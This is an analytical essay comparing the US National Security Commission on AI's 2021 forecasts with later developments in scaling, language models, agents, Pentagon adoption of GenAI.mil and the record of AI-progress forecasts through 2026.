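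The commission's forecast also included hybrid AI, the approach that Marcus favoured. It cited Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* for hybrids in general, as well as a paper that uses the laws of physics to guide a neural network that predicts lake temperatures. None of the footnotes on research frontiers cites the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues had published a month before Marcus's paper. The commission therefore gave policymakers one side of an ongoing dispute without mentioning the dispute.

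The expectation was defensible, since OpenAI's own researchers also thought that developers would have to add something to next-word prediction. In the GPT-3 paper's discussion of the model's limitations, they suggested images, learning from people's judgments, and reinforcement learning. The commission foresaw systems that combine several kinds of data, which covers images, but the draft's discussion of research frontiers does not mention the other two methods, both of which already existed.

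Edge computing means running AI on the user's device instead of in a data centre. The commission expected smaller chips that would train and run "the same models" with less energy, which would also protect privacy, since personal data could stay on the phone. The plan works if models stay the same size, but while chips improved, the best language models had grown a hundredfold in about a year. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes, many times the working memory of any phone in 2021. The forecast was not wrong, since phones did later run small language models, but the most capable systems ran in data centres.

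The commission's claims about reasoning were better supported. It wrote that even the most capable AI lacked common sense, meaning the ability to make ordinary assumptions about objects and people and to work out what will probably happen next. GPT-3's trouble with questions like whether cheese melts in the fridge supports this. For a remedy, the commission looked to better language understanding and to ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts and the relations between them. In an ontology, someone might record that a fridge is cold and that cold keeps cheese solid. The commission cited Cyc, a large catalogue of this kind, and a 2019 system that used transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, to build one automatically. It did not consider that a larger model might learn more of these facts from text alone, as the scaling hypothesis would predict.

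Some of the technical references were the commissioners' own work. The draft cites an article by Eric Horvitz on teaming and one by Steve Chien on space exploration. The overview quotes a 2019 magazine article by Andrew Moore, who wrote that what mattered was no longer how AI worked but what people could do with it. In the final version, NSCAI added a 2018 paper by Moore that describes AI as a "stack" of layers, to support its own list of what AI needs: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. It is normal for experts to cite their own work, but all of these sources predate GPT-3, which came out in 2020.

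### Narrow tasks and labelled data

In both versions of the overview, the commission described the limits of machine learning two footnotes before it first cited GPT-3. It listed four limitations: models are trained narrowly and transfer poorly to related problems, they need labelled data, they can learn and amplify biases in that data, and they have so many parameters that people find them hard to interpret.

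GPT-3 was also biased and hard to interpret, so half of the list fits it well. The statement about narrow tasks fits it only in the literal sense that OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token. The commission's example of poor generalisation was a change in the data a system receives once it is in use. For instance, a program that learned to find ships in clear weather may fail in fog. Going from predicting text to adding numbers is a much bigger jump, and GPT-3 managed it for small numbers, although it failed on some other tasks. After GPT-3, it made more sense to ask how far a system generalised than to write that such systems "lack generalization".

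If an intelligence agency wanted AI to help with 50 kinds of paperwork and trained a separate model for each on 5,000 labelled examples, people would have to label 250,000 documents. With a model like GPT-3 and 50 examples for each task, they would have to label 2,500. The results would have been too unreliable for most official uses in 2021, and GPT-3 still trailed specially trained systems on many tests. But the hundredfold reduction in labelling mattered a great deal to a commission that built much of its strategy on data.

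In the main text, the commission was more careful and wrote only that labelled data made "much of" current machine learning possible. That was true, since nearly every system a government department could buy in early 2021 was narrow and had learned from labelled examples. The footnote lacks this qualification, and a short clause on language models would have corrected it.

### "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence"

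The commission gave general AI one paragraph in the overview. The final version has the same heading as the draft and opens with the same sentence, which contrasts the "narrow and deep competencies" of AI so far with human abilities. In the draft, the commission went on to describe how people learn without anyone marking the right answers, carry skills from one task to another, and reason with a large stock of common sense. It then introduced the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some researchers use for the goal of taking AI beyond separate areas of expertise.

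NSCAI wrote that some researchers expected specific breakthroughs to lead to more general, human-like abilities, while others expected the field to keep extending AI's skills a little at a time. It said that more general AI would, on any view, need "significant progress" in all the research areas it had just listed. That claim was too strong. Supporters of the scaling hypothesis would not have agreed that general AI required progress in edge computing or in catalogues of concepts, though they were a minority and developers did later add new training methods to their language models.

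In the overview of its January 2021 draft, the commission wrote that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". It cited no survey of researchers, trend, or other source for this estimate. Two pages earlier, it had written that forecasting AI is difficult.

The commission's hedge, "in no way guaranteed," allowed for general AI to come later than expected, or never, but not sooner. Yet in the commission's own example of a failed forecast, progress had beaten expectations, since few people had foreseen how well machines would write. If the commission had applied that lesson to general AI, it would have given a range of dates and not only a distant one.

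A more charitable reading is that "breakthroughs" meant something close to human-level AI, which many researchers at the time also thought was decades off. That makes the sentence easier to defend, but it leaves out systems that fall between a program that finds ships and a machine with all the abilities of a person. Such systems could be moderately good at hundreds of tasks, and GPT-3 was an early and clumsy example. The gradual view that the commission described could have accommodated them, but the commission went straight on to the distant goal without asking what they would mean for security if they improved quickly.

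The estimate mattered for policy because the commission expected more general AI to have an "enormous impact" on the economy, society and security. Even a one-in-ten chance of its arriving within ten years would have justified some preparation, such as tracking the largest training runs or testing each new language model for unexpected abilities. The commission proposed neither step in this passage. It advised that the United States "should not shy away" from studying general AI and working towards it.

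### General AI in the research budget

The commission turned that advice into a recommendation in its detailed plan for chapter 11, *Accelerating AI Innovation*. It wanted Congress to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research from about $1 billion in 2020 to $32 billion a year by 2026. It asked the White House's science office to direct research money towards areas that mattered for security and growth but "may not receive significant private-sector investment". The last of its 11 examples was "Toward more general AI", though the list has no stated ranking, so the position may mean nothing.

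Under that heading the commission named five problems. GPT-3 had already made some progress on two of them.

| Research problem | GPT-3 in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Learn efficiently without supervision | Learned from unlabelled text, but needed 300 billion tokens of it |
| Gather and apply common sense | Weak, with errors about everyday physics |
| Build causal models that give sound explanations | Unknown |
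| Show self-awareness, self-assessment and self-control | Unknown |
| Use what it learned on one task to do another | Took up many new tasks from 10 to 100 examples, with uneven results |

This was a reasonable research agenda for problems that were far from solved, but its assumption about who would pay for the work was weak. When the January draft mentioned existing efforts to pursue general AI, the commission cited two articles. One lists four companies leading "the race towards Artificial General Intelligence", and the other lists nine companies doing "exceptional work" on it. The commission's own references therefore suggested that businesses were the main players. A company had also just made the most visible advance on the problem and was looking for customers, although the commission could have replied that businesses were still spending little, since GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million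 to train.

The first item on the list, "novel machine learning directions", has the same difficulty. NSCAI asked the government to support learning with few or no labels and transferring learning from one task to another, which OpenAI had just demonstrated at a scale no university had matched. Some of the commission's other choices were better, such as methods for testing AI systems, research on how several AI systems behave together, and standard ways to assess risk. Companies had less reason to pay for these because most of the benefits would go to others.

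To fund its boldest bets, the commission proposed an AI Innovator Award. The National Science Foundation would choose 10 to 20 researchers a year, up to 100 at a time, and give each about $5.5 million over five years for salary, staff and equipment. That is slightly more than Gwern's estimate of what it cost to train GPT-3, so a winner who wanted to study more general AI by OpenAI's method could have repeated the 2020 experiment only once, with almost nothing left to pay staff to examine the result.

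## Data, applications and government adoption

Most of the first half of the final report is about getting AI into government. The commission thought a country would gain an advantage mainly by turning AI into useful applications before its rivals did. It set the armed forces and the intelligence agencies a deadline of 2025, so this part of the report is easier to check against events than most.

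### The AI stack

In the technology overview, NSCAI listed six elements that an AI system needs and called them a stack.

| Element | Its role, according to the commission |
|---|---|
| Talent | Creates and manages all the other elements, and is therefore "the most essential requirement" |
| Data | Critical for most AI systems, above all labelled data |
| Hardware | Supplies the computing power to analyse growing pools of data and run applications |
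| Algorithms | Tell the system how to get from the data to answers |
| Applications | Make the answers useful for specific tasks |
| Integration | Fits everything into an organisation's existing data flows, decisions, equipment and tests |

The program that finds ships in satellite photographs shows how the elements fit together. Engineers and people who know ships (talent) collect photographs with the ships marked (data) and use a cluster of chips (hardware) to run a training procedure (algorithms). They then build a map of the ships (application) and connect it to the satellite feed and the officers who act on it (integration). The commission warned that people had historically underestimated integration. It cited two papers on software engineering, one of which compares machine learning to a high-interest credit card because systems that are quick to build can be expensive to maintain.

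The stack suits a narrow system like this one better than a language model. The commission treated computing power as a means of processing data, so a planner following its account would buy only enough to process the data. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model's performance also depends on compute, which is a reason to buy a hundred times more. A language model also needs a smaller application layer, because a user can create a new application by typing a sentence.

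In the letter that opens NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (October 2020), Schmidt and Work listed "computing, data, and talent", in that order, as the three things in which a country had to win. The letter also mentions a text generator, almost certainly GPT-3, that had recently produced prose "as if written by a human". It appears in a list with brain implants, a simulated dogfight and a "smart bullet" that shot down a cruise missile. Schmidt and Work took all of these as signs that AI was speeding up, and did not ask whether the text generator had been developed differently from the rest.

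### Users, data and first movers

In the introduction to its January 2021 draft, NSCAI described a feedback loop. A company with more users collects more and better data, which improves its algorithms and results and attracts still more users, until a few companies dominate. Search engines work roughly this way, using people's clicks to improve the ranking of results for later users. The commission worried that Chinese companies would win such contests abroad, and that Beijing could then collect foreigners' data and pressure their governments.

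Language models did not start with this loop. OpenAI trained GPT-3 mostly on public web pages, whose authors were not its customers, while companies with billions of users had not released anything comparable. The scaling laws also suggest that each turn of the loop would bring only a small gain. Under the formula Kaplan and colleagues measured, doubling the training text cuts the prediction error by about 6%, since 2^−0.095 is 0.94. A rival with half the data would be only slightly behind. A search engine may gain much more from extra users, because it needs fresh evidence about rare queries, so the loop could hold for search even if it is a poor guide to language models.

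The commission also believed in moving first. It wrote in the draft that "whoever translates AI developments into applications first will have the advantage", and in the executive summary of the final report that advances in AI "confer significant first-mover advantages". In its draft chapter on warfare, the commission made a somewhat different claim, that the military benefits of a new technology had historically gone to its best adopters more than to its best inventors. The two claims can conflict, since the first army to use a weapon is not always the one that uses it best. The commission tried to reconcile them with a maxim from the basketball coach John Wooden, "be quick, but don't hurry".

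The historical argument depends on the technology being available to everyone, as tanks were in the 1930s. This is less true of a technology that only a few companies can build, because everyone else can adopt only what those companies choose to sell. The assumption was fairly safe for the United States, since most of those companies were American, but an ally would have taken a greater risk by basing its strategy on it.

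The idea of an AI race has lasted. In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer responded to calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

### The plan for 2025

Schmidt and Work wrote in their letter that the government was "a long way" from being AI-ready, and that the business leaders on the commission were the most frustrated by this because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI. *AI and Warfare*, chapter 3 of the final report, defines an AI-ready Department of Defense as one whose personnel have basic digital literacy and access to the digital infrastructure and software they need to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. In its draft, the commission defined readiness for the intelligence agencies in nearly the same words, with "each stage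 of the intelligence cycle" in place of exercises and operations.

Neither definition contains a number. The commission wanted the Pentagon to set its own performance goals for readiness and design a network to connect the services' systems by the end of 2021. Without such goals, nobody could show in 2025 whether the department was ready.

The commission's draft described the Pentagon's data as "stovepiped, messy, or often discarded". It said that software updates and data-sharing agreements that took companies hours or days took the department months, and that the department still allocated its budget much as it had in 1961. Most service members used their powerful computers to write emails and make spreadsheets and slides. The best-known success was Project Maven, which had used AI since 2017 to recognise objects in drone video.

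To fix this, the commission proposed a shared "digital ecosystem", which existing programmes would join by 2025 wherever possible. It would include a catalogue of the department's data, ready-made environments for building AI, and a marketplace of software, trained models and cloud computing at pre-agreed prices. Each combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in one region or field) would get a software team to find, adapt and install AI applications. These teams would follow the example of the Army's "tactical data teams", in which three to six specialists work in the field on whatever problem a unit has. The commission also wanted the department to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development.

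Commissioners Moore of Google and Horvitz of Microsoft abstained from voting on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Chapter 2 recommended that the Pentagon buy more cloud services, which both companies sell.

The commission thought a shortage of skilled people was the greatest obstacle to meeting the deadline. It proposed a Digital Service Academy to train government technologists, a civilian reserve corps, and a Digital Corps modelled on the Army Medical Corps. It also wanted incentives for service members to learn programming languages. The sums in the interim report, such as $10 million for an Air Force programme to teach coding, were small by the Pentagon's standards. The draft's list of skills for junior leaders included probabilistic reasoning and data management.

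The draft's recommendations for the intelligence agencies were more radical. It asked them to immediately start automating every stage of their work, from choosing what to collect to distributing reports, and to run all available information through AI systems before an analyst saw it. Each finished report would come in two versions, one for people and one for machines. By 2030, AI would process a continuous stream of intelligence from all sources, and machines would do a growing share of the analysis as people came to trust them.

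The commission noted in its draft that language software already allowed "automated summarization of large quantities of text" and could answer questions about that text. It included this in a long list of military uses, alongside maintenance forecasts and drone swarms.

### Did the agencies meet the deadline?

In 2022 the Pentagon merged its Joint AI Center, which the commission had wanted to make the department's hub of AI expertise, into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the department set up Task Force Lima there to study how it could safely use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. The task force finished in December 2024 and was followed by a small unit that ran pilot projects. In the summer of 2025 the office signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI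 and xAI. Their combined maximum of $800 million was a tenth of what the commission had wanted the Pentagon to spend on AI research in a single year.

The Air Force had opened an experimental chatbot to its staff in June 2024, but the whole department got a tool only in December 2025, the last month of the target year. That tool was GenAI.mil, a web portal that at first ran on Google's Gemini. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives user counts for its first six months. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) and Graham give later ones. The last column compares these counts with the 3 million military and civilian workers who were to get the newest models on the portal, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

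| Date | Reported users | Share of 3 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | 3% |
| Mid-June 2026 | 1.5 million | 50% |
| Early July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | 57% |
| September 2026 | Over 2 million in one week | 67% |

These counts may measure different things. Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, while Graham's September figure covers a week. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that the portal had about 500,000 "power users", a narrower group equal to one worker in six.

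Measured by access to AI software, the Pentagon missed the deadline but closed most of the gap within nine months. The other parts of the commission's definition are harder to judge, because the portal's user numbers don't measure digital literacy or the use of AI in training, exercises and operations. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the department had cleared its version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. But much of the work the commission cared about most, such as targeting and intelligence analysis, is classified.

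The reported uses were also fairly modest. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) described officials using GenAI.mil to write the reports that lawmakers require from the department. This fits the commission's advice to the Pentagon to use commercial AI to speed up administration, but it is much less ambitious than the battlefield networks in the chapter on warfare.

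A year before the deadline, the intelligence agencies were behind, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the think tank that took on the commission's staff. In April 2024 it found that intelligence systems could not keep up with the growth of data. It called for rapid adoption of generative AI and warned of "surprise, intelligence failure" otherwise, according to Axios' *"Top secret" is no longer the key to good intel* (2024). SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* argued that the Pentagon still had no dedicated body to prepare the armed forces for future war. SCSP exists to press for such reforms, so it is likely to keep finding shortfalls, but its staff were well placed to know what the commission had meant by "AI-ready".

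The agencies have since made uneven progress. The CIA's OSIRIS system uses language models to summarise large amounts of public material, and analysts can question it through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. The commission had recommended this kind of AI analysis of open sources. Satellite images, intercepted signals and public sources suit AI because there is plenty of data and the results are measurable, while work with secret human sources and careful analytic judgment are harder to speed up. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects that within the next few years AI will become an everyday "co-worker" that helps analysts draft reports and test conclusions.

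### Was integration the slow part?

In its draft, the commission called the use of AI "a slog even after the science is settled". It expected many of the most important effects to come from applying existing methods, some of them more than ten years old. When the commissioners approved the report, Jassy likewise told them that such abilities could not appear instantly.

GenAI.mil launched three years after the release of ChatGPT, and ChatGPT itself took longer to join the platform. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) appeared in mid-June 2026, but ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing. By then, the public had been able to use ChatGPT for three years and nine months. Some of the delay was probably wise, because early chatbots made things up often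 enough to be dangerous in official work.

However, the number of users then rose nearly twentyfold in six months, which is too fast to call a slog. The commission's theory needs to distinguish between integrating a model built for one task and integrating a general-purpose model. Suppose a logistics officer wants to sort 10,000 repair reports by the part that failed. Under the commission's plan, a software team would find the reports in the data catalogue, get permission to use them, have people label some of them, train a model and connect it to the repair system. With a general-purpose model, the officer can upload the reports and describe the categories. Both methods need security approval for the software and permission to use the reports, but the second avoids most of the engineering.

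Approval and purchasing seem to have been the slow steps in agencies' adoption of chatbots. The commission had anticipated this, complaining about slow acquisition and asking agencies to accept each other's security approvals so that each would not have to retest the same software. Its warning about engineering has held up well where AI has to control equipment or combine secret sources, because the engineering burden there is still heavy.

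The draft's emphasis on talent has held up less well for this kind of tool. The portal gained users too fast for a new academy or reserve corps to explain its growth, and people can use it without programming. Skilled staff still matter for choosing, testing and securing the models. Users also need to recognise wrong answers, and the draft's lessons in probabilistic reasoning would help them do that more than its coding courses would.

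### General models from a few companies

The commission had imagined many applications, each fitted to a mission and often built by government teams working with contractors. By September 2026, the Pentagon's main portal offered a handful of general-purpose models. The best known were Google's Gemini and two later additions, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

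The draft suggests that the commission could have planned for this. A footnote on the digital ecosystem mentions companies "contributing pre-trained models", and the proposed marketplace would have had room for them. But the commission's table of military research priorities put better transfer between tasks and the fine-tuning of models in the near term, under the heading of more general AI, and listed only narrow AI beside them. Systems that learned from their operating environment were a long-term goal. The commission did not consider that the Pentagon might soon rent one model for hundreds of unrelated tasks.

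How the government should have prepared depended on whether departments would build many small applications or rent a few large models. Building applications requires developers, labelled data and a way to share code. Renting models requires testing each new version across many uses, preventing secrets from leaking, and having an alternative if a supplier raises its prices, withdraws a model or objects to a use. A fault in one model could also affect hundreds of offices at once, whereas a fault in a ship-finding program affects only its users.

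The commission recognised an older form of the risk of dependence, noting that promising AI programmes often remained tied to commercial vendors' proprietary software and data storage. It recommended common standards so that parts from different suppliers would work together. The portal partly follows that advice by offering several companies' models side by side.

General-purpose models also achieved one of the commission's aims in a way it did not expect. The commission wanted to "democratize AI development" and expected to do so by placing software teams beside people at every level, so that they could shape the tools they used. An officer who can describe a task in plain English and get a usable result has much of what those teams would have provided, at least for work with documents.

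### Which data mattered

The commission was right that data was critical but wrong about which data mattered most. Its plans centred on information the government already held or could pay people to label. The interim report proposed a programme to curate and publish data sets for researchers, and the draft called for the Pentagon to give priority to building large data sets for its core administration. The models that the department eventually adopted had instead been trained mostly on enormous amounts of unlabelled text that people had written for other purposes. Companies later paid people to write and rate example answers, a form of labelling, but this refined models that had already acquired most of their knowledge.

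An agency's private archive was therefore little help in building the most capable models. The Pentagon could not have trained a model like GPT-3 on repair reports. Its data became valuable again when people began to use the models. A chatbot can draft a report to Congress about a delayed ship only if someone gives it the shipyard's records. If the department has thrown those records away or locked them in an incompatible system, a better model will not help. So the commission's call for a data catalogue with proper access controls was good advice, although it had expected the data to be used mainly for training AI.

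Other parts of the data programme became less necessary. Language models can read reports written for people, so the case for producing a second, machine-readable version of every intelligence report is much weaker, except where a system needs exact coordinates or times in a fixed format. Labelling is still useful for specialised systems such as Project Maven, because the public web contains few good examples of military drone footage.

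## General-purpose models after the report, 2021 to 2026

In August 2021, five months after the commission delivered its final report, a new research centre at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a long study of systems that the commission had covered in a few sentences. The study gave GPT-3 and similar models the name "foundation models", which became widely used. The Stanford group chose the word "foundation" because such a model is central to whatever people build on it but incomplete by itself, so a hospital or a law firm still has to adapt it.

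The group argued that scale had given these models abilities that nobody had designed. Because one model worked for so many tasks, developers had a reason to build on the same few models instead of making separate systems, a trend the group called homogenization. Both improvements and defects in a foundation model reach every product that depends on it. Fifteen months after GPT-3 appeared, the group admitted that researchers did not clearly understand how the models worked, when they failed or "what they are even capable of".

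### How much text a model needs

In their 2020 paper on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models and to add training text much more slowly. In March 2022 Hoffmann, Rae and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should grow by √10, or about 3.2 times.

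*Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the earlier advice to a flawed method. Kaplan's team extrapolated from the early stages of many training runs rather than from finished runs, which made large models with short training look better than they were.

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute DeepMind had used for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It also beat GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams that run from high-school to professional level, it scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

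The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 tokens of text for each parameter. If *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, training takes about *C* = 6*ND* operations, so with *D* = 20*N*:

*C* = 120*N*², and therefore *N* = √(*C*/120)

GPT-3's training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, enough to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. OpenAI instead used fewer than two tokens per parameter. With the same compute, it could have trained a better model less than a third of the size, which would have been much cheaper to run.

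The new rule helps the commission's case a little, since it shows that data mattered more than the 2020 papers had suggested. A training run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute needs about ten trillion tokens under the new rule, compared with a little over one trillion under the old one. But those tokens were unlabelled text, while the commission's plans were for labelled data.

The rule also leaves out the cost of running a model, because it only minimizes training error for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may prefer to train a small model on far more than 20 tokens of text per parameter, since each answer then costs less. Models like these made it practical to run AI on phones, as the commission had expected.

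### From ChatGPT to agents

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chat interface to a descendant of GPT-3. OpenAI had trained the model further on example answers written by people and on people's rankings of the model's attempts, which made highly ranked answers more likely. Experienced users could already get much of the same behaviour from GPT-3 by giving it careful examples, but now anyone could set the model a task by describing it.

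GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and OpenAI reported that it scored 86.4% on MMLU when given five worked examples in the prompt. The Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt concluded in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the gain had come mainly from scaling up.

Progress in mathematics took more than larger models. In 2021 the best program solved 6.9% of MATH, a set of competition problems without multiple-choice answers. In mid-2022 Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, solved 50.3%. A year later a version of GPT-4 that had learned to write out its solutions step by step solved 69.6%. Writing out the steps helps because the model can use the earlier steps when it predicts the next one.

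From 2024, companies trained models directly for this kind of reasoning. The model writes pages of reasoning on a problem with a known answer, a program checks the result, and reinforcement learning makes the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more common. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were early examples. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The best score reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

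The same models became agents once developers connected them to other software. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or clicking a button, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model marks the job as finished. Over 2025 the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple tasks on an ordinary computer, rose from 24.5% to 72.6%.

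METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human expert. On 20 April 2026 the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

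By November 2026 AI was also speeding up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But agents did much worse at research without a clear right answer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents wrote their own research papers and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected them. It describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones, which fits the way companies train reasoning models.

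### Forecasts made at the time

Few people in early 2021 expected progress like this, and some people put numbers on their expectations. In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group paid for a contest on Hypermind, where professional forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. The contest covered four tests, each with a $5,000 prize pool, and 60 to 70 people took part. They gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would have reached on each test by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

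| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2: recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to mislead the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language-model results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. They had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected it even that soon. The size of the miss was partly luck, because Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecast closed. But the forecasters also missed on MMLU, and a more experienced group did little better on MATH. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group he had chosen for its good record and interest in AI, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance that scores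 would pass 50.3% by 2026.

Forecasters overestimated progress only on the altered images, which test robustness. The commission had expected researchers to concentrate on robustness over the decade, and the problem did prove slow to solve.

Forecasts improved once people had seen how fast scores were rising. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and the actual results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again too low on MMLU. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, and GPT-4's score was far above their predicted range. Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that simply combining the methods of Minerva and Chinchilla would give about 74%.

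In the second half of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 people over four months, including experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or pandemics, and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong prediction records. Hadshar describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for persuasive reasons as well as accuracy, which gave them time to think and a reason to listen to each other.

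The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasters' predictions with events. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four questions about AI.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score that AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score that AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
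| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes about one chance in four and the superforecasters one in ten. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology does not explain these low odds. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across the 38 questions with known answers, a simple rule that extended the current trend beat the typical individual forecaster. Finnveden had used much the same method for language models in 2020.

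By 2025 many forecasters had caught up with the pace of AI progress. In Epoch AI's comparison, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, almost exactly the result. Forecasts were still too low for OSWorld, at 60%, and 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

### What AI researchers expected

The commission had put breakthroughs towards more general AI "decades away", as did most AI researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers from late 2019, while the commission was at work. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, meaning machines that could do almost every task people can.

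The research group AI Impacts has asked a similar question repeatedly. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define "high-level machine intelligence" in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider only whether this would be feasible, not how quickly anyone would adopt it.

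| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Not comparable | 2061 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The date moved by one year between the first two of these surveys, when GPT-3 appeared, and by thirteen years between the last two, when ChatGPT appeared. So the research community as a whole drew no stronger conclusion from GPT-3 than the commission did. Researchers changed their minds only after the public had also seen the technology, although the 2022 respondents could not have known how quickly the next models would improve.

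These dates are rough. When Grace and colleagues asked the 2023 respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, their answer was 17 years away. When they were asked for the probability by particular years instead, their answers implied 34 years. In a separate question, respondents put the date when machines could do every occupation at 2116, nearly 70 years later than their date for every task, although the two questions are nearly equivalent.

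Forecasts of advanced AI have since moved earlier, though the expected date is less clear. AI Impacts titled the results of its next survey *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that expert forecasts had moved over five years from mid-century towards the near term. Central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power are now in the 2030s.

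### The question the commission did not ask

The commission misjudged the speed of progress, but so did other informed observers. Its failure to consider what would follow if scaling continued is harder to excuse.

The commissioners could have asked what a model with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would mean for the Pentagon, who could afford to build it and who else might use it, even if they thought it unlikely that models would keep improving at the rate Kaplan and colleagues had measured. Defence planners routinely prepare for wars they do not expect. The evidence available in January 2021 would have supported rough answers.

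The surveys of researchers also show why the distant middle date was the wrong one to plan around. In 2022, their combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060 and a 10% chance within seven years, by 2029. A government told only that the technology was "decades away" would not have known about the earlier possibility.

In 2021 the scaling hypothesis was one of many conjectures held by a minority of specialists, and most of the others have come to little. The commission could not have written a chapter about each of them, but it did cover uncertain technologies, such as quantum computing, in its chapter on related fields. That same year, the Stanford group asked much of the question the commission had left out. Its study covers what the models might do in law, healthcare and education, how they might affect inequality and the economy, and how they might be misused.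 The group was made up of academics with no duty to advise on defence, so asking the question depended more on an interest in the models than on secret information.

### Timelines in 2026

Even forecasters who expected very fast progress have struggled to predict its speed. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in early 2026 that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75%.

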